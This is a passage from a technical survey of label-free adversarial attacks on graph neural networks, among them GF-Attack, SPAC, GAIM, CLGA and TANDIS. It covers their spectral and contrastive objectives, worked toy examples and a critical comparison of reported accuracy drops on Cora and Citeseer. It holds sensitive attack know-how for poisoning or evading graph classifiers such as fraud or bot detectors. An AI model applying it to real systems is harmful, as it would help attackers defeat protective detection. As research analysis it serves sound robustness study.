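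The next table uses node 3 of the six-node graph to show what the score measures. It gives the first factor, computed with exact eigenvalues, for two layers and with two patterns kept. The last column gives the classifier's score for node 3. The attacker wants to push this score below zero.

| Change | GF-Attack's first factor | Classifier's score for node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 3–1 or 3–2 | 1.66 | 1/3 |
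| Add 3–5 or 3–6 | 0.68 | 1/5 |
| None | 0.63 | 1/2 |
| Remove 3–4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Without using class labels, the factor separates the changes that hurt node 3's classification from the one that makes it safer. It ranks the harmful changes in the wrong order, since adding an edge is the better first move, but the attacker with full labels also considered all of them useful.

### One edge per target

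Chang and colleagues let the attacker change a single edge at each target node. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for a two-layer GCN:

| Network and type of attack | Clean accuracy | Random change | RL-S2V | GF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, poisoning | 80.2% | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Cora, evasion | 80.2% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Citeseer, poisoning | 72.5% | 1.6 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
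| Citeseer, evasion | 72.5% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

GF-Attack did better than RL-S2V in every row, although RL-S2V as published learns from true labels. It was also much faster, taking about 13 seconds per target on Citeseer, compared with 223 for RL-S2V. But the absolute effect was modest. In the evasion test on Cora, the GCN lost about one in seventeen of its correct answers. Larger budgets made the attack stronger.

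The first version of the paper reported a larger drop on Cora, 7.6 points, with essentially the same loss for the GCN. RL-S2V and random changes also did more damage in that version, so part of the difference probably comes from the test set-up.

GF-Attack needs neither labels nor queries, but it makes assumptions about the victim model. The first version uses one loss for GCNs and another for DeepWalk and LINE, two methods that learn embeddings from the links alone. It also needs a value for K, the number of layers. The extended version proves that, when enough smooth patterns are set aside, the loss for a deep model is a lower bound on the loss for a shallower one. An attacker can therefore choose a fairly large K and still attack shallower models. K = 5 worked best in most tests.

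The published algorithm still chooses its loss according to the assumed type of model. But in the extended version's main experiments, Chang and colleagues used the GCN loss against every victim, and it lowered DeepWalk's accuracy on Cora by 10 points. On Citeseer it lowered DeepWalk's accuracy by 12.4 points, slightly less than the 13.2 points from an earlier attack built for DeepWalk. A wrong guess about the type apparently weakens the attack only a little against these models, all of which smooth information over the graph. It could weaken the attack more against a model designed for networks with low homophily, where the rough patterns may carry the useful information.

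### SPAC: moving the whole spectrum

As Kohli and Sikdar point out, attacks on the spectrum can do without queries to the model. Few researchers have pursued them, however, and Mafi and colleagues still describe this line of attack as sparse in 2026. The main successor to GF-Attack is SPAC, short for "spectral attack", which Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, designed to lower accuracy over the whole graph. It drops the features entirely and maximises the distance between the normalised Laplacian's eigenvalues before and after the attack:

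$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\lambda_i - \lambda'_i)^2}$$

The reasoning is that a GCN's filter is a function of these eigenvalues, so changing them as much as possible should change the filtered features too.

Trying every set of edges is out of the question. SPAC gives each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 instead, which stands for a partial flip: 0.3 on a missing edge adds three tenths of an edge. The distance now changes smoothly as these numbers change, and the attacker can compute which way to adjust each one. After every adjustment, the attacker brings the numbers back within the permitted range and the budget. After 100 rounds, the attacker treats them as probabilities and draws the actual flips at random. (The calculation breaks down if two eigenvalues are equal, as happens in symmetric graphs like the six-node one, so SPAC adds a tiny amount of noise to the edges.)

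Each round requires computing all the eigenvalues, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. A faster version, SPAC-approx, tracks only the 128 lowest and 64 highest eigenvalues. It computes them exactly every tenth round and uses a quick estimate like GF-Attack's in between, and its time grows with the square of the number of nodes. On Cora, the full attack took 213 seconds and SPAC-approx took 75. SPAC-approx was only slightly weaker. In an evasion test with 5% of the edges changed, it raised a GCN's error rate from 18.4% to 21.2%, while the full attack raised it to 22.0%.

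Both versions store a number for every pair of nodes, which would be half a trillion numbers for the million accounts in TwiBot-22. GF-Attack uses only pairs that include the target. This also suits a fraudster better, since he usually can't change connections between other people's accounts.

### Where the spectrum misleads

SPAC should tend to link separate groups, since adding edge 2–5 raised the second-smallest eigenvalue so much. There is little direct evidence for this. Lin and colleagues show a drawing of one artificial graph, in which SPAC adds edges between clusters and removes edges within them. They also counted edges on Cora, but for a variant called SPAC-CE, which maximises the classification loss along with the spectral distance and therefore uses labels. SPAC-CE added more edges between classes than the same attack without the spectral term.

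The distance counts eigenvalue movement in either direction, which leads to a bad choice in the six-node graph. Adding 2–5 gives a distance of 0.33, but deleting the bridge 3–4 gives 0.41, the largest of all 15 possible single changes, even though deleting the bridge only helps the classifier. GF-Attack's score avoids this mistake because it rewards only changes that let more of the rough patterns through. One edge is a seventh of this graph's edges, so the example is weak evidence about Cora, but it shows that a large spectral distance need not mean damage.

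An attack can also do damage when the distance is small. Suppose an attacker makes eight changes so that nodes 3 and 4 trade places, with node 4 now joined to nodes 1 and 2, and node 3 to nodes 5 and 6. The graph keeps the same shape and eigenvalues, so the distance is zero. Yet node 3 now scores −0.5 and node 4 scores 0.5, and the classifier gets both wrong. The eigenvalues depend on the graph's shape but not on which node is where. That information is in the eigenvectors, and Lin and colleagues list control over them as the next thing to add.

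### Choosing nodes by random walks

Attackers can also leave the links alone and alter the features of a few accounts, which means deciding which accounts to alter and how. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) deals mainly with the choice of accounts. Its attacker may change 1% of the nodes but not the best-connected ones, just as a real attacker could hardly take over a celebrity's account.

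They use a random walk, in which a walker at a node either stays or moves to one of its neighbours, with equal chances for each option. Let $M$ be the table of these chances. After L steps, a walker who started at node j is at node i with probability $[M^L]_{ji}$. In an L-layer GCN that takes plain averages, this is also the weight with which node i's features enter node j's output, apart from the learned weights and the effect of ReLU. A node's importance is the total over all starting points:

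$$I_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} [M^L]_{ji}$$

For a one-step random walk on the six-node graph, nodes 3 and 4 have an importance score of 7/6 and the others 11/12, so the attacker would start with the two bridge nodes. Ma and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected rise in the victim's loss is proportional to this score. The true labels affect the size of the rise but not the ranking of the nodes.

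The first version of the attack picked the nodes with the highest scores. As the feature changes grew, the GCN's loss on Citeseer rose almost linearly, but its accuracy soon stopped falling. Loss can keep rising as the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions for nodes it already misclassifies. The highest-scoring nodes also tend to influence many of the same neighbours.

The corrected version, GC-RWCS, spreads the attack out. For each node, it marks the 30 nodes with the most influence on it. It picks the candidate with the most marks, crosses off the nodes that this candidate influences, excludes the candidate's neighbours from later choices, and repeats. The number of random-walk steps need not match the number of layers in the model. Ma and colleagues used four steps against models with two and seven layers, and other values gave similar results.

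A follow-up by Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, gives this correction a firmer basis. Each node j has a threshold, and the model misclassifies it once the total influence of the altered nodes exceeds that threshold. The thresholds depend on the true classes and the victim's weights, which the attacker doesn't have. The attacker therefore assumes that they are random. With a uniform distribution, this amounts to choosing the set S of altered nodes that maximises

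$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min\Big(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji},\; a\Big)$$

The cap a means that influence on a node stops counting once the node has received enough. Greedy search works well on sums of this kind, and the attacker still chooses nodes using only the graph.

### The direction of a feature change

An attacker who changes a feature must choose whether to raise or lower it, a choice that doesn't arise with edges, which can only be present or absent. Suppose the attacker has chosen node 3 in the six-node graph and can shift its feature by 4. Lowering it to −3 makes the classifier misclassify nodes 1, 2 and 3. Raising it to 5 affects only node 4. In Cora, each node has 1,433 features, one per word, and the attacker has to know which words suggest which topic.

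Both papers get this information from labels. In the 2020 experiments, Ma and colleagues computed the gradient of the victim's loss, measured against the true classes, with respect to each feature and averaged it over all nodes. They took the 2% of features with the largest average gradients in magnitude and shifted them on every chosen node in the direction that increases the loss. They acknowledge that this uses the victim's gradients, although the attack is meant to work without access to the model. They describe it as a stand-in for domain knowledge that an attacker would have in practice, such as knowing that age helps to predict income. The follow-up replaces the victim with 20 separately trained GCNs, which removes the dependence on the victim's gradients, but those GCNs also learned from labels.

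The tests with randomly chosen nodes show the size of the effect, because these nodes received the same label-derived feature changes. All figures are accuracies on Cora. JK-Net combines the outputs of several layers, seven in this test, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Experiment and victim | Clean | Random nodes | Nodes chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, JK-Net | 85.8% | 68.8% | 53.3% |
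| 2020, GCN | 85.6% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| 2021, GCN | 85.5% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| 2021, GAT | 87.7% | 71.5% | 55.9% |

Random nodes account for between 47% and 61% of the damage in these rows. Choosing the nodes, which requires no labels, contributes the rest. A feature change in an arbitrary direction would presumably do harm too, so these figures don't mean that half the attack's strength comes from labels. But the table also doesn't show that an attacker without labels would achieve these results.

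A test on artificial data comes closer to the promised setting. Ma and colleagues generated two networks of 3,000 nodes with ten features each, and told the attacker a couple of the most important features but nothing about the trained model. On the first network, GC-RWCS cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, while attacking random nodes cut it to 79.3%. On the second, picking the best-connected permitted nodes did as well as GC-RWCS. The attacker needed no labelled examples, but it knew part of the rule behind the classes, because the researchers had used those features to generate the labels.

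Ma and colleagues also say that GF-Attack needs access to the victim's embeddings, and they present their own setting as stricter. But GF-Attack's published algorithm takes only the adjacency matrix, the features, a target and a few parameters, so its setting is stricter than theirs on access to labels.

### GAIM: choosing nodes and features together

*GAIM*, by researchers at Visa, removes the division between choosing nodes and choosing features. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, train a linear surrogate, the same simplified GCN that Nettack uses. For a candidate node i and a nearby node j, a feature change $\epsilon$ at i shifts j's margin between its current class ĉ and another class c by

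$$\alpha_{ij} \sum_{d} (w_{dc} - w_{d\hat{c}})\,\epsilon_d$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ comes from the graph, and $w_{dc}$ is the surrogate's learned weight connecting feature d to class c. The attacker can then easily find the best change by moving each feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of the difference in brackets, and keeping the few changes that contribute most. The attacker counts how many nearby nodes each candidate can push into a single wrong class, and attacks the candidates with the highest counts.

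GAIM's surrogate, like Nettack's, needs a class for each training node. Yang and colleagues call the setting strict black-box and give the attacker neither the victim's parameters nor its predictions, but they don't say where the surrogate's training labels come from. If the attacker can't use the victim's predictions and hasn't guessed the classes, the labels must be the true ones, so GAIM as described is a label-dependent attack.

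Using labels seems to make the attack stronger. With 1% of the nodes altered, GAIM reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.3% to 67.6%, while the best competing method reduced it only to 80.0%. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues replaced the tailored changes with one shared change for all the chosen nodes, as in the earlier attacks. The GCN's accuracy then fell only to 77.7%, compared with 67.4% for the full method. Much of GAIM's advantage thus comes from the part that relies most on class-specific weights. Its lead over the competing methods is less certain, because the 2021 attack left the GCN at 83.5% in GAIM's tests, a weaker result than picking nodes at random, although its designers had reported 68.8% in their own. That attack also outperformed GAIM against GAT on Cora.

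An attacker without true labels could train GAIM's surrogate on cluster assignments, as BBGA does. In principle, that is enough for the general attack. For the version of GAIM that pushes nodes into a class the attacker chooses, the attacker would also need to know which class each cluster corresponds to.

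## Attacks that damage learned representations and neighbourhoods

Some systems learn in two stages. A model first turns every node into an embedding without using labels. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings, or use them for another task, such as recommending new links. Damaging the embeddings can harm all of these tasks. The first stage is a suitable target for an attacker without labels, because it doesn't use labels either.

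### Poisoning random-walk embeddings

DeepWalk is an older method of this kind that isn't a GNN. It takes random walks through the graph and gives similar embeddings to nodes that often appear close together on a walk. In the six-node graph, a walk that starts at node 1 has a 1/2 chance of being at node 3 after one step, but only a 1/6 chance of being at node 4 after two. Nodes in the same triangle therefore get more similar embeddings than nodes in different triangles.

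Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, showed how to poison these embeddings. The attacker changes a fixed number of edges so that DeepWalk's training loss is as high as possible after it trains on the changed graph. This loss measures how badly the embeddings reproduce the walks, so it doesn't depend on node classes. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) attacked DeepWalk and a similar method, LINE, at about the same time, to degrade link prediction.

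The random sampling is an obstacle, because the attacker can't compute a gradient through it. Bojchevski and Günnemann get around this with an earlier result. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk does the same thing as compressing a matrix, namely the logarithm of

$$M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r\right)D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A$$

after raising any entry below 1 to 1. Here $P^r$ contains the chances of getting from one node to another in r steps, and T is the largest number of steps at which two nodes still count as close. The matrix D holds each node's number of links, vol(A) is twice the number of edges, and b is a training setting. An embedding with K numbers per node can keep only the K strongest patterns in the compressed matrix. The loss is whatever remains:

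$$\sqrt{\sum_{p=K+1}^{N} \sigma_p^2}$$

where the $\sigma_p$ are the strengths of the patterns (the singular values), from strongest to weakest. The attacker tries to make this remainder large. GF-Attack, published a year later, does much the same to the filter inside a GNN.

Recomputing the remainder for every possible edge would take too long, so Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how each edge changes the eigenvalues, which takes a few seconds. (GF-Attack uses the same formula, rewritten for the Laplacian.) They also leave out the logarithm and replace the singular values with upper bounds. Despite these shortcuts, the estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss on a citation network. To add edges, the attacker scores 20,000 random candidates and picks the best ones.

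On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges lowered a classifier's score by more than 23%. On a citation network of 2,810 papers, removing 500 edges, or 6.3%, lowered the score of a classifier trained on DeepWalk's embeddings by 5.2 points. Removing the same 500 edges lowered a GCN's score by 2.3 points, but removing only 250 lowered it by 3.3, which suggests that the GCN figures are fairly noisy.

The paper assumes an attacker who knows the data and the model completely. This assumption is weaker than it sounds for DeepWalk, because the graph and a few settings determine the embeddings, apart from random variation. The attacker doesn't need to know any secret weights.

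Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack does not depend on labels, but their version for making a classifier get one particular node wrong does. They train a classifier on the clean embeddings and choose the edge changes that most reduce the margin of the target's true class. If the attacker may make three more changes than the target has links, the classifier gets 78% of the targets wrong on average, compared with 34% for random changes.

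### CLGA: raising the contrastive loss

Graph contrastive learning has largely replaced random walks for learning embeddings without labels. It makes two altered copies of the graph, called views, by randomly deleting some edges and blanking out some features. A shared encoder, usually a GCN, computes an embedding for each node in each view. Training makes a node's two embeddings more similar to each other and less similar to those of other nodes.

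For node i, with embedding $a_i$ in the first view and $b_i$ in the second, the loss is

$$\ell_i = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{j \neq i}\left[s(a_i, a_j) + s(a_i, b_j)\right]}{s(a_i, b_i)}\right), \qquad s(a,b) = \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(a,b)}{\tau}\right)$$

where sim is a similarity score, such as the cosine, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The total adds this up over all nodes, with each view taking a turn as the first one.

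Suppose a node in the six-node graph has two embeddings with a similarity of 0.9, and its similarity to each of the other nodes' ten embeddings is 0. With τ = 0.4, the loss is about 0.72. If an attacker changes the graph so that the similarity between the node's two embeddings falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 1.35. The attacker can compute both losses without knowing any node's class.

The Contrastive Loss Gradient Attack, or CLGA, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, tries to make this loss as high as possible after training. It goes through these steps:

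1. Train the encoder on the current graph.
2. Draw two random views and compute the contrastive loss. For every pair of nodes, compute how the loss would respond to a small change in that pair's entry in each view's adjacency matrix, and add the two results.
3. Repeat step 2 for several pairs of views and add everything up.
4. A positive total means that adding an edge should raise the loss, and a negative one means that removing an edge should. Among the pairs where the appropriate change is possible, flip the one with the largest total, and never flip it again.
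5. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

The sum in step 2 reduces the effect of random differences between the two views. Suppose an edge survives in the first view but not in the second. Removing it from the first or adding it to the second would make the views more alike and lower the loss, so its gradient is positive in the first view and negative in the second. Both gradients can be large even if the edge matters little in the original graph. Adding them mostly cancels them out, whereas an edge whose gradients have the same sign in both views keeps a high score.

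CLGA computes each gradient with less work than Metattack because it treats the trained encoder as fixed instead of backpropagating through its training. But it retrains the encoder after every flip, so changing 10% of the 5,278 edges in Zhang and colleagues' version of Cora means training about 527 times. Like SPAC, it also has to store a number for every pair of nodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing these demands by flipping several edges per round, stopping the training early, or considering only the accounts that the attacker controls.

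CLGA did more damage than Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack when contrastive learning was run on the poisoned graph. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings was 68.1% accurate after CLGA and 76.7% accurate after the older attack. On Citeseer, the figures were 53.7% and 66.1%. When DeepWalk learned the embeddings of the poisoned Cora network instead, the older attack, which targets DeepWalk's loss, did slightly more damage, with accuracy at 62.8% compared with 63.8% after CLGA. An attacker who knows which method the operator uses therefore has some advantage, even without labels.

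A higher contrastive loss usually means more classification errors, although this isn't guaranteed because the loss contains no classes. Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive embeddings reflect the classes because linked nodes tend to share a class, and the researchers found that both CLGA and Metattack reduce this homophily. CLGA thus seems to do much the same kind of damage as an attacker who knows the labels and deliberately links nodes of different classes.

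Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers had judged contrastive learning fairly robust mostly by testing it against attacks that need labels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) also found that simple tests overestimate its robustness compared with attacks adapted to the method.

*VGFL-SA* (Chen and Zhou, 2025) applies the same idea to federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. Here, each organisation has different information about the same people, such as their friendships or their purchases, and sends only embeddings to a central server. Before training, the attacker uses gradients from a contrastive loss to change links in one organisation's graph. To make the views that this loss compares, the attack rewires edges with a preference for well-connected nodes and shuffles features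 between nodes. Even an insider may lack labels, because the organisations can't share them with one another.

### Contrastive learning as a supplement to labels

An attack can use a contrastive loss and still rely on labels. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) introduced Metacon, which uses a contrastive loss to improve Metattack but still uses the true labels of the training nodes.

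Zhan and Pei had noticed on Cora that Metattack concentrates its changes around training nodes. Yoon and colleagues started from this problem and counted the changes on Citeseer, where 10% of the nodes had labels. Of about 182 changed edges, an average of 177.5 were between a labelled and an unlabelled node, and only 0.5 were between two unlabelled nodes. Yet about 81% of all possible pairs consist of two unlabelled nodes. This happens because only labelled nodes count in the surrogate's training loss.

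Metacon therefore trains the surrogate with

$$\mathcal{L}_{sur} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{con}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the labelled nodes. In the basic version, the second is a contrastive loss on the unlabelled nodes. It compares the surrogate's class probabilities for a node in the original graph with those for the same node in an altered copy. The weight λ balances the two loss terms. The rest of the attack works like Metattack, which also uses predicted classes to measure the damage.

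The basic version compares every node with every other and needs 22.4 GB of memory on Cora, against 5.5 GB for Metattack. A second version, Metacon-D, mainly compares the columns of the probability table, one per class, and needs 6.3 GB. With 5% of the edges changed, Metacon-D reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 75.3%, while Metattack reduced it to 76.9%. On Citeseer, Metacon-D reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 63.9%, and Metattack reduced it to 65.9%. So the contrastive term makes a label-dependent attack a little stronger, but the experiment doesn't show that it could replace the labels.

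Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the contrastive term with one that rewards the surrogate for predicting which nodes are linked. This term covers unlabelled nodes too and needs no classes, but it made the attack weaker than plain Metattack, leaving the GCN with an accuracy of 77.9% on Cora and 70.2% on Citeseer. They argue that the extra term has to serve the same goal as classification. They prove that the contrastive loss does so under simplifying assumptions, including balanced classes and a model without ReLU, because it is then an upper bound on the classification loss. An attacker without labels has to find a substitute that is related to the classes in this way, and can't directly check whether the choice was good.

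Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, ran into a similar difficulty. A graph foundation model converts graphs from many fields into a common representation before performing any task. Some of these models build the representation from the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. A natural label-free attack would rotate these patterns as far as possible from their original position, but the gradient of this objective is zero on the clean graph. It gives no starting direction because a small change in either direction moves the representation away from its starting point.

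Kumar and Mishra's main attack therefore raises the model's classification loss, which requires labels. They also derived an attack on edges from a formula for how eigenvectors respond to small changes. On one model, OpenGraph, changing a tenth of the edges with this attack made 15% of the correct predictions wrong, five times as many as random changes did. According to their analysis, any attack that moves a node's representation a long way changes the prediction only if the classifier is sensitive to movement in that direction.

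### TANDIS: replacing a node's neighbours

TANDIS (Targeted Attack via Neighborhood Distortion), an attack by Sharma and colleagues, doesn't depend on any particular way of learning embeddings. It is an evasion attack on one target node at a time, and the attacker doesn't know the labels, the victim model or the task that model performs.

Most GNNs compute a node's embedding from the nodes around it. Others, such as P-GNN, use its position in the graph, but nearby nodes still tend to get similar embeddings. Sharma and colleagues conclude that an attacker who replaces enough of a node's neighbourhood will change its embedding in either case, and probably the prediction too. They measure the replacement by the Jaccard distance:

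$$\delta(t) = 1 - \frac{|N_k(t) \cap N'_k(t)|}{|N_k(t) \cup N'_k(t)|}$$

Here $N_k(t)$ is the set of nodes within k steps of the target t before the attack, and $N'_k(t)$ is the corresponding set afterwards. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no nodes in common.

Finding the edges that maximise this distance is NP-hard even for k = 2, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof uses the set cover problem: given some sets of items, can you choose b of them that together contain every item? To turn this into an attack, make a node for each set and each item, and link every set to its items. Give the target one neighbour that the attacker can't remove, and let the attacker link the target to b of the sets. The target's two-step neighbourhood gains the chosen sets and all their items, so the distance is largest when the chosen sets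 contain as many items as possible. An attacker who could always find the best links could therefore solve set cover. (In the published proof the target starts with no neighbours, which would make the distance 1 after any addition. The permanent neighbour repairs this.)

Picking the best edge at each step isn't guaranteed to come close to the optimum either. Such guarantees usually require that adding an edge never lowers the score and that an edge adds less the later it is added. The Jaccard distance satisfies neither condition.

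### How TANDIS learns to choose edges

TANDIS replaces the Jaccard distance with a smoother measure and trains an agent to increase it.

The smoother measure uses embeddings from a Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN. A GIN adds up the data of a node's neighbours instead of averaging it, so it can distinguish neighbourhoods with the same average, such as one with two identical neighbours and one with three. Its only input here is each node's identity, so it needs no node features. Sharma and colleagues train it without labels to produce embeddings that show which nodes are near each other.

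Let $z'_u$ be the GIN's embedding of node u in the changed graph. The new measure is

$$\hat{\delta}(t) = \frac{1}{|N_k(t)|}\sum_{u \in N_k(t)} \lVert z'_t - z'_u \rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{|N'_k(t)|}\sum_{u \in N'_k(t)} \lVert z'_t - z'_u \rVert$$

The first term is the average distance from the target to its old neighbours, and the second is the average distance to its new ones. If the neighbourhood is unchanged, the two terms cancel. The measure is high when the target has moved far from its old neighbours and close to its new ones.

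The agent adds or removes one of the target's links at a time and, like RL-S2V, uses Q-learning to find out by trial and error which changes work best. The reward for each change is the increase in $\hat{\delta}$, which the attacker can calculate without the victim model's outputs or the true classes, both of which RL-S2V needs. The agent estimates the value of each change with a separate GCN and a small neural network, which do take the node features as input.

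Sharma and colleagues train the agent once per dataset, on 40% of the nodes, and then reuse it for every target and every budget. Training takes up to three hours on PubMed, their largest network. Attacking a new target with a budget of B edges then takes only B runs of the agent's network, without the GIN. On PubMed, this made TANDIS more than 1,000 times faster than GF-Attack, not counting the training. In their tests, RL-S2V needed separate training for each budget.

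In a test with ten targets, Sharma and colleagues compared the agent with a greedy search that measures the distortion for every possible edge and always picks the best one. The greedy search did about 20% more damage but took over 10,000 times as long.

### Equal distortion, different result

The Jaccard distance counts how many neighbours change, without regard to their classes. The six-node graph shows why this matters. Node 3 starts with neighbours 1, 2 and 4 and a score of 0.5, and the attacker has three changes with which to push the score below zero:

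| Changes | New neighbours of node 3 | Distortion, one step | Distortion, two steps | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3–1 and 3–2, add 3–5 | 4, 5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | −1/3 |
| Remove 3–1 and 3–4, add 3–5 | 2, 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Remove 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two options give the same one-step distortion, because each keeps one of the three old neighbours and adds a new one. But only the first makes the classifier mislabel node 3. In the second, node 3 keeps a neighbour from its own class and loses one from the other class, which undoes most of the damage.

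Counting nodes up to two steps away separates these two options but doesn't solve the problem. If the attacker can make only one change to node 3's links, removing the bridge to node 4 gives a two-step distortion of 0.6, and every other change gives 0. Yet removing the bridge only helps the classifier. The third row of the table is worse still: isolating node 3 gives the largest possible distortion and leaves the classifier with only the node's own, perfectly informative feature. (The embedding version of the measure is undefined for an isolated node, because it divides by the number of new neighbours.)

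The embedding version doesn't use classes either. The only information the GIN has about each node is its identity, and the agent gets the features but uses them only to predict the distortion. An attack that surrounded a paper with unfamiliar papers on its own topic would receive a full reward.

This is less likely in a large citation network. On Cora, most of a paper's neighbours share its topic, while most of the other papers belong to the six other topics, so replacing old neighbours with new ones will usually bring in papers from other classes. The measured distortion supports this a little, since it tended to be larger when the new links went to nodes with less similar features, although the correlation was only −0.20. In a network with two equally large classes, about half of the randomly chosen new neighbours would belong to the target's own class. In a network with low homophily,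 few of the old neighbours would share the target's class, so they wouldn't have helped the classifier in that way.

### How much damage TANDIS did

Sharma and colleagues tested TANDIS on node classification, link prediction and "pairwise node classification", where the model predicts whether two nodes share a class. They attacked five models: GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which all combine data from neighbours; P-GNN, which is position-based; and GNNGuard, which is designed to resist poisoning.

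Ngo and colleagues warn that many evaluations choose targets in a way that leaves out well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. Sharma and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they attacked the test nodes one after another instead of selecting a few, though on PubMed they used a random tenth of them.

The next table shows the results for node classification when the attacker changes a single edge. The numbers are percentage drops relative to the original accuracy, in the order TANDIS / GF-Attack / RL-S2V:

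| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.2 / 5.0 / 3.4 | 33.2 / 4.9 / 4.6 | 41.6 / 36.9 / 2.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 2.6 / 2.9 / 3.8 | 10.8 / 4.9 / 5.7 | 9.7 / 3.8 / 2.3 |
| GAT | 8.0 / 1.7 / 3.8 | 6.9 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.9 / 36.5 / 2.7 |
| P-GNN | 4.9 / 3.3 / 7.9 | 4.1 / 3.7 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 3.4 / 2.1 |
| GNNGuard | 12.6 / 2.5 / 7.4 | 7.5 / 4.3 / 9.9 | 13.7 / 11.7 / 5.2 |

On Cora, the GCN was 81.6% accurate before the attack. TANDIS's relative drop of 19.2% leaves it with about 66%, compared with 77.5% after GF-Attack and 79% after RL-S2V. Chang and colleagues reported a similar result for GF-Attack (a loss of 4.8 points, or 6%), so TANDIS's lead here doesn't come from GF-Attack performing unusually badly in this test.

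TANDIS did the most damage in 10 of the 15 cases. On GAT, however, GF-Attack was about three times as effective as TANDIS on Citeseer and scored 36.5 to TANDIS's 20.9 on PubMed. RL-S2V, the only one of the three that uses true labels, did the most damage in three cases, each by a small margin.

With larger budgets, the difference between TANDIS and GF-Attack shrinks. On Citeseer it reverses slightly. With 5, 10 and 20 edges, the average drop over the five victims was 35.6% for TANDIS and 36.7% for GF-Attack. TANDIS did better on Cora, especially against P-GNN, where 20 edges caused a drop of 81.1%, compared with 45.8% for GF-Attack.

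These mixed results are hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim that, across all three tasks, TANDIS on average causes a drop more than 50% larger than GF-Attack's (the abstract says "up to 50%"). For node classification on Cora and Citeseer, the average drop over all victims and budgets was 31.3% for TANDIS and 27.0% for GF-Attack, so TANDIS's was 16% larger. Averaging the ratios of the two drops in each test instead gives an advantage of 55%. The 16% is a better guide to what an attacker would gain, because the 55% depends heavily on a few one-edge tests in which GF-Attack did hardly any damage, such as 2.5% against GNNGuard on Cora.

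TANDIS's lead over GF-Attack was more consistent on the other two tasks, except on PubMed. In link prediction on Cora and Citeseer, TANDIS did more damage than GF-Attack to most victim models and about the same to GAT and P-GNN on Citeseer. In pairwise classification on those two datasets, the attacks tied only against GAT on Citeseer. On PubMed, with a budget of one edge, GF-Attack did more damage to link prediction in two of the three models tested, and neither attack lowered pairwise accuracy by more than 2%.

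When Sharma and colleagues measured distortion with a GCN's embeddings instead of the GIN's, the attack on Cora became stronger against victims that combine neighbours' data and weaker against P-GNN. An attacker who can guess what kind of model a platform uses could therefore get better results than those in the table, still without using labels.

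## How much strength an attack loses without labels

TANDIS and GF-Attack usually did more damage than RL-S2V, although RL-S2V is the only one of the three that learns from true labels. This is weak evidence about how much labels help, because RL-S2V is an early attack and not a strong one. Metattack or a gradient attack on the victim model itself would be a fairer comparison. The papers that introduced SPAC and CLGA both include comparisons of this kind.

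### SPAC beside better-informed attacks

Lin and colleagues let every attack change 5% of the edges, about 264 on Cora, and counted how many of 1,000 test nodes a GCN then misclassified. The GCN had trained on 20 labelled nodes per class. In the table, PGD-CE is a white-box attack that follows the gradient of the victim's own loss, and Meta-Train and Meta-Self are the two versions of Metattack. All figures are error rates. (Lin and colleagues print fractions under a percent heading, so their 0.220 means 22.0%.)

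| Attack | Needs true labels | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.4% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Evasion: random flips | no | 18.9% | 30.1% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| Evasion: GF-Attack | no | 19.8% | 31.1% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Evasion: SPAC | no | 22.0% | 31.4% | 21.2% | 35.4% |
| Evasion: DICE | yes | 20.5% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 32.9% |
| Evasion: PGD-CE | yes | 23.7% | 34.9% | 16.7% | 44.1% |
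| Poisoning: random flips | no | 18.9% | 30.9% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Poisoning: GF-Attack | no | 19.5% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 33.4% |
| Poisoning: SPAC | no | 22.2% | 33.8% | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| Poisoning: DICE | yes | 20.7% | 31.0% | 24.6% | 30.6% |
| Poisoning: Meta-Train | yes | 29.0% | 39.2% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
| Poisoning: Meta-Self | yes | 42.7% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 59.0% |

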